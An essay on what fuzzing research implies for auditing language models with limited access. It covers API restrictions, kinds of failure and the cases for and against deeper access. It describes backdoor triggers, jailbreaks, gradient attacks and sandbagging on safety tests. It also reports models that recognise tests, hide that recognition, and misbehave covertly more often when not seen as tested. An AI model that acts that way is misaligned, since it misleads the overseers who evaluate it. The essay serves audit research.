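# What fuzzing research implies about finding language model failures without weight access

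## Fuzzing, levels of access and kinds of model failure

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds faults in software by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Security engineers use it mostly on code that reads files or messages from untrusted sources, such as image viewers, browsers and network services. *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020) reports that the method has found thousands of security vulnerabilities and that Microsoft's development rules require it at every interface where untrusted data enters a product.

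A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, also takes input from strangers. People who test such models from outside the company often work much as a fuzzer does, sending many prompts and looking for bad replies. Few of them can see inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders often get only an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model on the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much this limits an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that being able to query the model is the necessary minimum, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, consider it too little. Fuzzing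 researchers have spent decades on a closely related question, measuring how much it helps to see inside the program.

### The fuzzing loop

The term "fuzzing" comes from a class project Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in autumn 1988. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of random characters to 88 standard programs across seven versions of UNIX. On each of the six versions with tabulated results, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that ran to the end and printed nonsense passed.

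Later fuzzers run a loop, which Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) set out as a general algorithm in *Fuzzing*. Godefroid gives the example of a program that takes a whole number x, adds 3, and aborts if the result is 13. The tester starts with a valid input, called a seed, such as x = 0. The fuzzer mutates the seed, for instance by overwriting one of its bytes with a random value, and runs the program on the result. (Other fuzzers generate inputs from scratch, following a grammar that describes the format.) An oracle decides whether the run counts as a failure, in this case by checking whether the program aborted. Many fuzzers then use feedback from the run. If the run did something new, such as reaching a line of code that no earlier input had reached, they keep the input as another seed. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests so far have executed. The loop repeats until the time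 budget runs out.

Only x = 10 makes this program abort. Godefroid puts the chance of hitting it with a random 32-bit number at one in 2³², about one in four billion, which in practice means never. Starting from a good seed makes the bug much easier to find. If the seed is 0, it differs from 10 in only one of its four bytes, so a fuzzer that overwrites one random byte of the seed has about one chance in 4 × 256, or 1,024, at each attempt. It will probably find the bug within a few thousand runs, without access to the code. If the seed differed from 10 in all four bytes, the same fuzzer would not find it. Real file formats behave similarly, and Godefroid considers a diverse set of well-formed seeds crucial to random fuzzing.

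The loop can also be applied to a language model, using only the text that goes in and comes out. Suppose a pharmacy puts a chat assistant on its website, and the assistant must never recommend more than the daily dose on the pack. The seed is an ordinary question about a painkiller. To mutate it, the tester rewords it, translates it, adds a claim to be a nurse, or has a second language model write two hundred variants. To execute the tests, the tester sends each variant through the API. The oracle, which can be a person, a script that extracts the number, or another model, decides whether the dose in each reply is too high. For feedback, the tester keeps the prompts whose replies came nearest to the limit and builds the next batch from them.

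### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

Fuzzers differ most in what information they get from each run. In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box testing adds limited information from inside the program, typically coverage, and white-box testing can analyse the code. On Godefroid's example, a white-box fuzzer runs the program once with x = 0 and records that the run took the harmless path because x + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses that condition and gives x + 3 = 13 to an equation solver. The solver returns x = 10, which triggers the bug on the second run.

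Fuzzing researchers define the levels of access differently. Manès and colleagues use black-box, grey-box and white-box but admit that the distinction "is not always clear", since black-box fuzzers may collect some information and white-box fuzzers often have to approximate. Godefroid names black-box, grammar-based and white-box fuzzing as the main approaches and treats grey-box as a mixture. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, classify generators by the assumptions built into them. Their black-box generator is typically built with knowledge of the format of valid inputs, and they reserve the term "hidden-box" for one built with no knowledge at all. By that standard, Miller's random characters were hidden-box testing, while a tester who writes fluent English prompts for a chat assistant already knows a good deal about the input it takes.

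### Where a model differs from a program

Godefroid's program aborts every time it receives x = 10, but a language model can give a safe reply to a prompt once and a dangerous reply the next time. This is because it normally draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats the model as a probability distribution over outputs for each input, and a black-box tester observes only samples from it. One safe reply therefore doesn't show that a prompt is safe. If a prompt fails one time in a hundred, a tester who sends it a hundred times has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

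Failures are also harder to recognise in a language model, because identifying bad advice takes interpretation and identifying a crash does not. Software testers have oracles that detect more than crashes, and some of the types that Gopinath and colleagues list suit language models well. An explicit oracle checks the output against a written rule, for example that it must be valid JSON, a common data format. A differential oracle gives the same input to two systems and flags any disagreement. A metamorphic oracle changes the input in a way that should not matter, such as the patient's first name, and checks that the advice stays the same. None of these can settle whether a reply is manipulative or reckless. Somebody has to judge that, and judges both miss failures and flag acceptable replies. Godefroid lists the absence of false alarms among fuzzing's advantages over static code analysis,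 but fuzzing a language model loses this advantage when the oracle relies on such judgements.

Language inputs make a chat model easier to fuzz in one way and harder in others. Random changes to a structured file usually break its format, and the program rejects it before much of the code has run. A chat model accepts almost any string, so few tests are wasted this way. But Manès and colleagues define fuzzing by inputs that reach beyond what a program expects, and nobody can say where the expected inputs end for a chat model. Flipping random characters mostly produces typos. Useful mutations change the meaning, tone or setting of a request, which requires a person or another language model. Casper and colleagues point out that the space of possible inputs is too large for evaluators to get a complete picture, so they have to rely on rules of thumb about which prompts are relevant.

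Finally, a neural network has few explicit branches. Conventional code is full of conditions like the test for 13, and both coverage and equation-solving depend on them. A language model performs largely the same multiplications and additions whatever the prompt, so the first prompt executes nearly all of its code and later prompts add almost no coverage. The numbers being multiplied and added do change with the prompt, so a tester who wants a signal from inside the model needs access to them. Providers differ widely in how many of these numbers they release.

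### Levels of access to a language model

The levels below run from the least access to the most.

| Level of access | What the tester can read or do |
|---|---|
| Text replies | Send prompts and read the text that comes back |
| Log-probabilities | Read the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a chosen token, and often to its closest rivals |
| Embeddings | Read the vector of numbers by which a model represents a token or a text, and measure how close two inputs lie |
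| Fine-tuning through an API | Train the hosted model further on chosen examples and query the altered version |
| Gradients and activations | Read the numbers the model computes while processing an input, and calculate how small changes to the input would shift a chosen score |
| Full weights | Copy the model, run it anywhere, and inspect or alter any part of it |

The last two levels differ only in whether an outsider can copy the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, a developer lets an outsider run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface that prevents copying. In their comparison of techniques, this permits every attack and every form of internal analysis that full white-box access permits.

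Labels such as "grey-box" are a poor guide to these levels of access, because AI researchers use them in conflicting ways. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues define even "black-box" access to include reading the model's raw reasoning, switching off safety filters and querying a version without harmlessness training, none of which an ordinary API customer can count on.

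In late 2026 an ordinary customer of the leading providers gets little beyond the first row of the table. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities and the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google was offering log-probabilities to Gemini users on Vertex AI in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a view into the model's choices. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic lets software written for OpenAI's API call its Claude models, but the log-probability field always comes back empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI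 SDK 相容性*.

OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users in May 2026 and will let nobody start a new job from 6 January 2027. It still sells embeddings, but these come from separate models such as text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI kept when it announced other shutdowns in its *Deprecation notice*. They show how the embedding model arranges texts, which may or may not resemble how GPT-6 does. Outside testers therefore normally have little more than API-only access, which lets them only send inputs to a hosted model and read its text replies.

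### Five kinds of failure

How much this restricts a tester depends on the kind of failure. Some failures are hard to find because the inputs that trigger them are hard to generate. Others are easy to trigger, but the oracle cannot detect them. In other cases, the tester has been querying a different model from the one in use.

To describe the difficulty of generating the input, let D(x) be the share of ordinary use that consists of input x, and let p(x) be the probability that the reply to x is a failure. The failure rate in ordinary use is then the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all inputs.

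A **frequent failure** is one for which this sum is large enough to notice. A legal assistant that invents a court case in one of every twenty answers has a failure rate of 5%, so a few hundred ordinary questions will expose it.

A **rare failure** can come from ordinary inputs, but with very low probability. The pharmacy assistant might misplace a decimal point and recommend ten times the right dose once in ten million conversations. This could happen because every dosage question carries the same tiny risk, in which case repeating one question many times works as well as asking different ones. It could also happen because a few unusual but innocent phrasings fail almost every time, in which case the tester has to try many different phrasings to find them.

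A **triggered failure** appears only when the input contains something specific that almost never occurs in ordinary use. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular nonsense word, in which case it inserts a security hole. If someone planted that link in the training data, it is a backdoor. For inputs with the word, p(x) is close to 1 and D(x) is close to 0, much as with the number 10 in Godefroid's program. Casper and colleagues list backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) among the failures for which query-only methods have proved unreliable.

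A **silent failure** does not show in the visible output. For example, a model might deliberately answer chemistry questions wrongly during a safety test so that its developers judge it harmless. Even if it did this on every question, each reply would look like an honest mistake. More prompts do not help if the oracle passes every reply. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to the model's reasoning can help to tell apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability, but this requires more access than text replies alone.

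The kinds can overlap. A backdoor that makes a model's investment advice slightly worse for one company's customers is both triggered and silent.

A **serving failure** is a mismatch between the model behind the API and the model that somebody tested or declared. A hosting company might, for example, replace a model with a compressed copy that is cheaper to run and keep the old name. The mismatch can also arise without intent to deceive. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the version evaluators tested is too different from the final product. A model name in an API request also doesn't have to identify one fixed set of weights. OpenAI documents that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, which is not a failure because the alias is openly declared. But if a provider declares nothing, a tester with only API access has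 to work out from the replies whether the model has changed.

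## Three views on testing a model without its weights

Opinions on how much a tester with only API access misses fall into three broad groups. Some developers and evaluators think API access is enough to find most of what matters. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs access to the model's internals and to documents about how the developer built it. Other researchers want developers to release a few chosen signals from inside the model, much as grey-box fuzzing uses a few signals from inside a program. The groups overlap. Benjamin Bucknall, for instance, co-wrote both the paper by Casper and colleagues and a leading proposal for partial access.

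### The case for testing through the API

Few people defend API-only testing as a principle. Google came close in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, when it wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Google had a point, because source code reveals little about how a trained network behaves, but it did not mention the weights, which that behaviour depends on.

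According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives outside assessors the models it intends to release. It gives deeper access, such as a "helpful-only" version that answers even harmful requests, only when an evaluation requires it.

One reason to test through the API is that users and most attackers reach the model there, with its filters and tools in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes adversarial testing as trying to get around safeguards with techniques malicious actors might use. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks people who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work that way too.

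More effort can also change a result greatly, even with the same access. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. The institute's experts also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, then used Codex to build a program that carried the jailbreak from one turn to the next. Both examples concern failures that anyone can recognise once they happen, such as a successful break-in, so they don't show whether more effort would find failures that the model conceals.

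Knowing the likely inputs can partly replace information from inside the system. Godefroid advises that once the easy software bugs are gone, fuzzing has to become smarter, either by analysing the code or by using guidance from people, such as a grammar of the input format. Testers of a chat model can supply plenty of such guidance because they know the language it takes as input. Even Casper and colleagues concede that some of the most effective attacks on language models rely on people to write or steer the prompts. Unguided testing can also find more failures per hour if it is fast enough, as when a guided test is ten times as likely to find a failure but takes a hundred times as long.

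*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) argues for more access, but it also gives some support to testing through an API alone. Bucknall and Trager classified 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models used only an API, while none of the 19 on alignment or the 25 on interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) did. They concluded that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time. One interviewee said there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs. This evidence shows that API-only work is productive, but not what share of failures it finds, since nobody knows how many there were.

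Sharing weights also risks theft. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost, and can also remove its safety training. Developers also have reason to guard activations, which may help an outsider reconstruct the model, and log-probabilities, which can reveal details of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack.

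Outsiders who accept deeper access also give up some independence. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. An ordinary customer can test the public model without such an arrangement. However, *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US agency NTIA, warns that researchers may face claims that they broke a contract or circumvented the terms of service. The developer could also record the questions used in an API test, because it runs the server. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

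### The case for full access

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without being able to read or change its source code. Since no tester can cover every input, the result depends on the tester's guesses about which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter caught the request first.

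They next argue that testers with white-box access can mount stronger attacks. With gradients, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an input would make a bad reply more likely, apply the best one, and repeat. This is harder with text than with images, because there is nothing halfway between two words, but gradients can still suggest which words to try. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of this method. Some estimate the gradient from a large number of queries. Others run the gradient search on an open-weight model and send the resulting prompt to the closed one, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. Testers with only API access can also use a surrogate model like this.

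White-box searches also find different failures. They often produce strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. Researchers can also attack the activations directly instead of changing the text. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors, are easier to provoke this way, so a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence. But a failure provoked this way is weaker evidence of danger, because there may be no text a user could type that would put the model in the same state.

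The argument from interpretability is that access to a model's internals could let a tester rule out some failures, whereas failing to find a bad reply in a finite number of queries doesn't prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Through the API, the auditor can only compare the model's replies to conservative and liberal users. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. If no classifier could do so, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. The logic is sound, but few capable models would pass this test, because a model that understands what users write about themselves will usually represent their politics somewhere, whether or not it panders to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge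 that such methods are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing large models remains an open problem.

Fine-tuning can expose abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, an auditor who can fine-tune it can find out whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. The distinction matters most if the weights may leak or if customers can fine-tune the model, but it also matters for a closed model because a jailbreak can expose the same knowledge.

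Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations obtained without access to a model's internals. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan and the applicant has a legal right to know why. An auditor with only black-box access can change details in the application one at a time and see which change reverses the decision, but they report that such methods often fail to identify the real cause. Asking a language model for its reasons works no better, since its stated reasons tend not to match how it reached the answer.

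Auditors need information that even full access to the weights would not give them, so Casper and colleagues ask for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Knowing what the developer has already tested lets auditors look elsewhere, and reading the training data may reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also argue that a poor audit may be worse than none, because it can lead the public and regulators to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

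To reduce the risk of theft, Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors de facto white-box access through the developer's servers, or having them work in a secure room at its offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. They suggest that legal safeguards could reduce the risk of a leak to about that posed by the developer's own staff. They admit that designing a secure and flexible interface is an unsolved problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of the model's internal numbers.

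Godefroid's case for white-box fuzzing rests on a similar claim about search, as in his example of the test for 13. It also has practical support, since Microsoft's white-box fuzzer found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, even though the company usually ran it last. But Godefroid recommends using both methods because black-box fuzzing is simple and fast. The parallel with language models is also incomplete, because a solver can return an input that is certain to reach a given line of code, while a gradient only helps identify which changes to a prompt are worth trying.

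The newest arguments for full access concern models that can tell when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, whose written reasoning sometimes included remarks about being in a test. Deleting these remarks raised the share of runs with covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found signs in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview that the model recognised a test at a rate of 6.5%, but its written reasoning mentioned this at a rate of only 0.8%.

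These findings are a serious problem for API-only testing, but they didn't all require the same access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow but which takes far less access than having the weights. The Mythos figures required access to activations. By themselves, they show that the model recognised tests without writing that it had, but not that it misbehaved elsewhere. However, Apollo Research notes that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition.

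Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further and argues that testing the finished model will not be enough. A model might learn to pursue a hidden goal during training and, by the end, conceal it too well for anyone to find. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the training data and the developer's decisions during training. Apollo thinks hidden goals are likely easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this. It plans to carry out such assessments itself.

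### The case for partial access

Grey-box fuzzing became attractive because a small signal can save a great deal of searching. Another of Godefroid's examples is a program that reads four characters, checks each one separately, and aborts only if they spell "bad!". If the seed is "good", all four characters are wrong, so a fuzzer that overwrites one random byte of the seed at a time can never trigger the bug. A fuzzer that generates all four bytes at random has about one chance in four billion per run. A grey-box fuzzer also records which lines of code each run executes. When it hits a correct character, the program executes a new line, and the fuzzer keeps that input and continues from there. It needs about 2,100 runs on average to trigger the bug, without reading or solving any of the program's conditions.

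This works because the program checks the characters one at a time, so each correct character increases coverage. If it compared all four in one step, coverage would not change until the whole word was right, and the grey-box fuzzer would do no better than the black-box one. For a language model, log-probabilities might show similar partial progress. A change to a prompt could raise the chance of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand. A tester who read only a few replies would see refusals before and after the change, but one who could read the probability would know to keep it.

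For AI models, the corresponding proposal is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls what each outsider can do with it. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial customers have. Bucknall and Trager aim for "minimally sufficient access", the least that a given piece of research requires. They recommend that developers set up a research API with these features:

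- information about the model, such as its size, its training data and which version is answering;
- the raw scores behind each token, and control over how the model samples from them;
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out;
- fine-tuning;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

This list does not include activations or gradients. Researchers who are trusted more could get more sensitive access, case by case. Version information would also help with failures in how a model is served.

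Some of these features reduce the work of testing without making the attacks stronger. Bucknall and colleagues note that a tester who can read the probability of each answer doesn't need to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right. Charnock and colleagues add that this could partly make up for a short evaluation period. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Access to a model's reasoning can also help testers interpret its answers. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even though it had information suggesting that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. But OpenAI had let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that 52% of these runs showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control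 runs. This gave Apollo more reason to be cautious about the result than the answers alone would have.

Supporters of partial access admit that it has limits. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that for interpretability work "you'd need everything". Another thought that an API could support some experiments on a model's internals without revealing the numbers, while a third expected even such an API to give away much of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes, since a backdoor may remain very hard to find through black-box queries even for an evaluator with the full training data.

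It is also unclear how much of the benefit partial access provides and how much of the risk it avoids. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as research questions which auditing methods each form of access makes possible and how each affects the risk of theft. The claim that a few signals give most of the benefit with a fraction of the risk is plausible and has a precedent in fuzzing, but nobody has established it for language models in general.

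### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers can differ from one kind of failure to another.

1. **Does inside information speed the search enough to repay its cost?** The cost includes computing time, the developer's staff time and the risk of a leak. A tester who can't get gradients may be able to spend the same money on many more queries.
2. **Does the failure show in the output?** If it does, a tester can at least hope to reach it by sending more and better prompts. A silent failure calls for other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or activations.
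3. **How rare is the trigger?** Ordinary questions are enough for frequent failures. For a triggered failure, much depends on whether some signal tells the tester that a prompt is getting closer.
4. **What does a clean result prove?** API testers can estimate how often a model fails on the kinds of input they sampled. Casper and colleagues want evidence about the worst case, which sampling can't supply. A gradient search that comes back empty doesn't settle the worst case either, because a better search might still succeed.

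## What access to the code adds when fuzzing software

Software testers can measure how much access to the code helps by testing the same program with and without that access and comparing the results. It helps a great deal in some cases and not at all in others, depending largely on what kind of condition an input must meet to reach the bug and how much the tester already knows about the program's input.

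### Searching for one exact value

In Godefroid's example, a bug appears only when a 32-bit input equals 13, so a random input triggers it about once in 4.3 billion runs. At a thousand runs a second, finding the bug takes about 50 days on average.

If a program compares such a value one byte at a time and the tester can see each match, as in the "bad!" example, the tester can try the 256 possible values of each byte in turn. This takes at most 4 × 256, or 1,024, runs, or about one second at the same speed. For a value n bytes long, byte-by-byte search needs at most 256 × n runs, while blind search needs about 256ⁿ.

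A constraint solver can satisfy a single condition in one attempt, but several conditions together are harder. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar's *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, which introduced Microsoft's white-box fuzzer SAGE, describes a program that checks four characters separately and aborts if at least three are right. Four checks with two outcomes each give 16 paths through the program. A search that starts from the input "good" and works through the paths in order first triggers the abort on its eighth run. Each additional check of this kind doubles the number of paths, so no solver can explore them all in a large program.

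A tester who knows the right value needs neither feedback nor a solver. Every PNG image begins with the same eight bytes. A random generator would produce them once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, but anyone who has read the format's specification can write them down. *FormatFuzzer* (Dutra, Gopinath and Zeller, 2021) uses this kind of knowledge by converting a description of a file format, after some manual refinement, into a generator of valid files. Users of a commercial file editor had already written more than 200 such descriptions. The tool works without feedback from the program under test. Combined with ordinary fuzzers, it reached code that they had missed on their own, and it exposed previously unknown memory errors in two media programs, ffmpeg and timidity.

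Any comparison of black-box and white-box testing therefore depends on what the black-box tester knew about the input. A white-box fuzzer seems much stronger than one that sends random bytes, but its advantage seems smaller when the black-box tester has learned about the input from the manual.

### What SAGE found at Microsoft

SAGE takes the conditions that a program checks while reading a valid file, reverses them one at a time, and solves for a new file each time. It then runs the program on the new files, ranks them by how many new instructions they make the program execute, and repeats the process with the highest-ranked file.

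Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, give figures for one such round on a large Office application reading a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.46 billion instructions, and SAGE obtained 25,958 conditions to reverse. The solver produced a new file for 2,980 of them and found the rest impossible to satisfy. Analysing the run took 46 minutes and solving the conditions took another 16. Each new test therefore took about 1.2 seconds to generate, before SAGE ran it, which is far longer than changing a few bytes at random takes.

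Microsoft evidently thought the extra computation was worthwhile, since it ran SAGE for more than 400 machine-years. SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered in Windows 7. Teams usually ran it last, after static analysis and black-box fuzzing had missed those bugs.

Because SAGE ran after the other tools, the result shows that white-box fuzzing added a great deal to what Microsoft was already doing, but not which method is better on its own. The earlier tools had the first chance at the easy bugs. SAGE might have found many of these too if it had run first, so its share may understate its power. But Bounimova and colleagues report no comparison in which black-box fuzzers got the same additional machine time. With more time or better seed files, those fuzzers might have found some of the bugs credited to SAGE. The one-third figure also covers only the bugs that somebody found,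 so it doesn't measure SAGE's share of all the bugs in Windows 7.

A critical flaw in how Windows handled ANI files, which store animated cursors, offers something closer to a direct comparison. Extensive black-box fuzzing and static analysis had both missed the flaw, but SAGE found it without any knowledge of the format. However, Microsoft already knew about the flaw when Godefroid and colleagues tried SAGE on it, and a single known bug is weak evidence about the average case. The more than 30 new bugs they found in shipped Windows applications are better evidence that SAGE could find bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

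Experiments with planted bugs allow tighter control, because the researchers know what there is to find. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for more than 80 years of processor time. Combining random mutation with symbolic execution, the analysis that SAGE uses to collect its conditions, was highly effective. However, many of the planted bugs were triggered when certain input bytes equalled a chosen constant, which is where a solver has the greatest advantage. Grey-box fuzzers could also find such bugs with simple additions, such as a dictionary of likely values or comparison splitting, which rewrites the program to check a long value in smaller pieces so that each correct piece shows up as new coverage.

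The same programs contained 50 real, publicly reported bugs, and none of the eight fuzzers found any. Bundt and colleagues suggest that planted bugs tend to lie closer than real ones to the code that fuzzers execute anyway. A large advantage on planted bugs may therefore shrink, or become impossible to measure, on real ones.

### Web services with and without the source code

Testing a web service is closer to testing a language model through an API. Programs send requests to the service over a network, and a black-box tester sees only the replies. Services that follow the common REST design usually publish a specification listing the requests they accept and the parameters each can contain.

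*Black-Box and White-Box Test Case Generation for RESTful APIs* (Martin-Lopez, Arcuri and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on four open-source services, using more than 40 million calls. The black-box tool, RESTest, built its requests from the specification and from information the researchers added, such as realistic YouTube video IDs and rules about which parameters can appear together. The white-box tool, EvoMaster, monitored the code as it ran and gradually changed its requests to execute more of it. The researchers also combined the two by starting EvoMaster from RESTest's requests. The table gives the share of program statements that each method executed with the smaller of two budgets, which was between 5,000 and 100,000 calls depending on the service.

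| Service | Purpose | Black-box | White-box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTcountries | Facts about countries | 74.9% | 73.6% | 79.7% |
| YouTubeMock | Imitation of YouTube's search | 81.9% | 26.0% | 86.3% |
| Ohsome | Statistics on map data | 74.0% | 20.4% | 75.1% |
| LanguageTool | Proofreading | 46.6% | 35.3% | 45.0% |

The black-box tester did far better on YouTubeMock and Ohsome because both services check their parameters strictly before doing any work. At this budget, they rejected every request EvoMaster generated. Access to the code did not make up for EvoMaster's lack of information about what a sensible request looks like, and neither did 20 times as many calls, which raised its coverage to 47.3% on YouTubeMock and only 21.2% on Ohsome.

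The results on faults are less clear. Martin-Lopez and colleagues counted the endpoints, or separate functions of a service, that returned a server error. Only the combined method found a faulty endpoint in all four services. But it found the one in YouTubeMock only with the larger budget, and then in half of its runs. The black-box tool was never run with that budget. White-box testing was, and it found no faulty endpoint in YouTubeMock, so the starting requests clearly helped. Black-box testing triggered server errors in all 122 endpoints of Ohsome, but these probably came from a few faults in code that the endpoints share.

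A larger study, *Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* (Zhang and Arcuri, 2022), found the opposite. It compared seven black-box tools on 19 services and found that EvoMaster, which has both black-box and white-box modes, covered the most code. Zhang and Arcuri then ran EvoMaster for an hour at a time with and without guidance from the code, ten times on each service. Guidance raised average coverage from 45.4% to 52.9% and the average number of faults found from 36.5 to 39.9. Zhang and Arcuri develop EvoMaster themselves and advise some scepticism whenever a tool wins a comparison run by its own developers, but they cite an independent study by Kim and colleagues that also found white-box testing better.

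The gain from guidance varied widely between services. Across all 19, guidance added a net of about 64 faults per round of tests, and 47 of these came from a single industrial service. Without that service, the average gain falls from 3.4 faults to about 0.9. On ocvn-rest, guidance cut coverage from 35.3% to 24.8%. EvoMaster's measures of progress did not work there, so the search had nothing useful to follow and explored less of the program than random requests did. Many services also crash as soon as they receive an invalid value, so random testing can find many faults without getting far into the code.

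The two studies disagree mainly because their black-box testers were given different information. Zhang and Arcuri gave theirs the published specification but none of the hand-written information that Martin-Lopez and colleagues supplied. On RESTcountries, where requests are simple and that extra information matters little, both studies found a small difference between the methods. Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured 74.9% without the code and 73.6% with it, while Zhang and Arcuri measured 74.9% without it and 77.1% with it.

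Domain knowledge can't always replace access to the code. Nearly all of the industrial service's endpoints required a string matching a complicated pattern that the specification didn't mention. EvoMaster could recover the pattern by tracking how the code used its input, but a tester outside the company would have had to guess it or ask. On YouTubeMock, by contrast, anyone familiar with YouTube could supply a valid video ID.

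Testers of a chat model also start with this kind of everyday knowledge, which should help them find failures that occur in recognisable situations. It helps much less if the failure depends on a secret phrase, which is like the industrial service's undocumented pattern.

### Test generators written by an AI agent

AI coding agents have made it much cheaper to give a fuzzer knowledge of a program's inputs. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 the source code of seven Java libraries and up to an hour to write an input generator for each. A generator is a small program that produces random but well-formed inputs, such as valid JavaScript for a library that compiles JavaScript. Average costs ranged from about $8 to $13 per generator. On four of the seven libraries, at least one version of the agent's generators covered significantly more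 code than generators written by people.

Vikram and Padhye then tested whether coverage guidance still helped. They ran each generator for three hours in two ways, once producing inputs at random and once keeping and mutating the inputs that reached new code. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. Guidance raised coverage by an average of 40% for the human-written generators. For the three versions of the agent, the average changes were −0.1%, +0.8% and +2.0%, and none of the improvements on individual libraries was statistically significant.

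A library that handles compressed BZip2 files shows why. The human-written generator produced random bytes, which the library almost always rejected, so guidance had a lot to improve and raised coverage by 229%. The agent's generator wrote the correct header, checksum fields and compression tables from the start, so most of its files were valid and guidance had little to improve.

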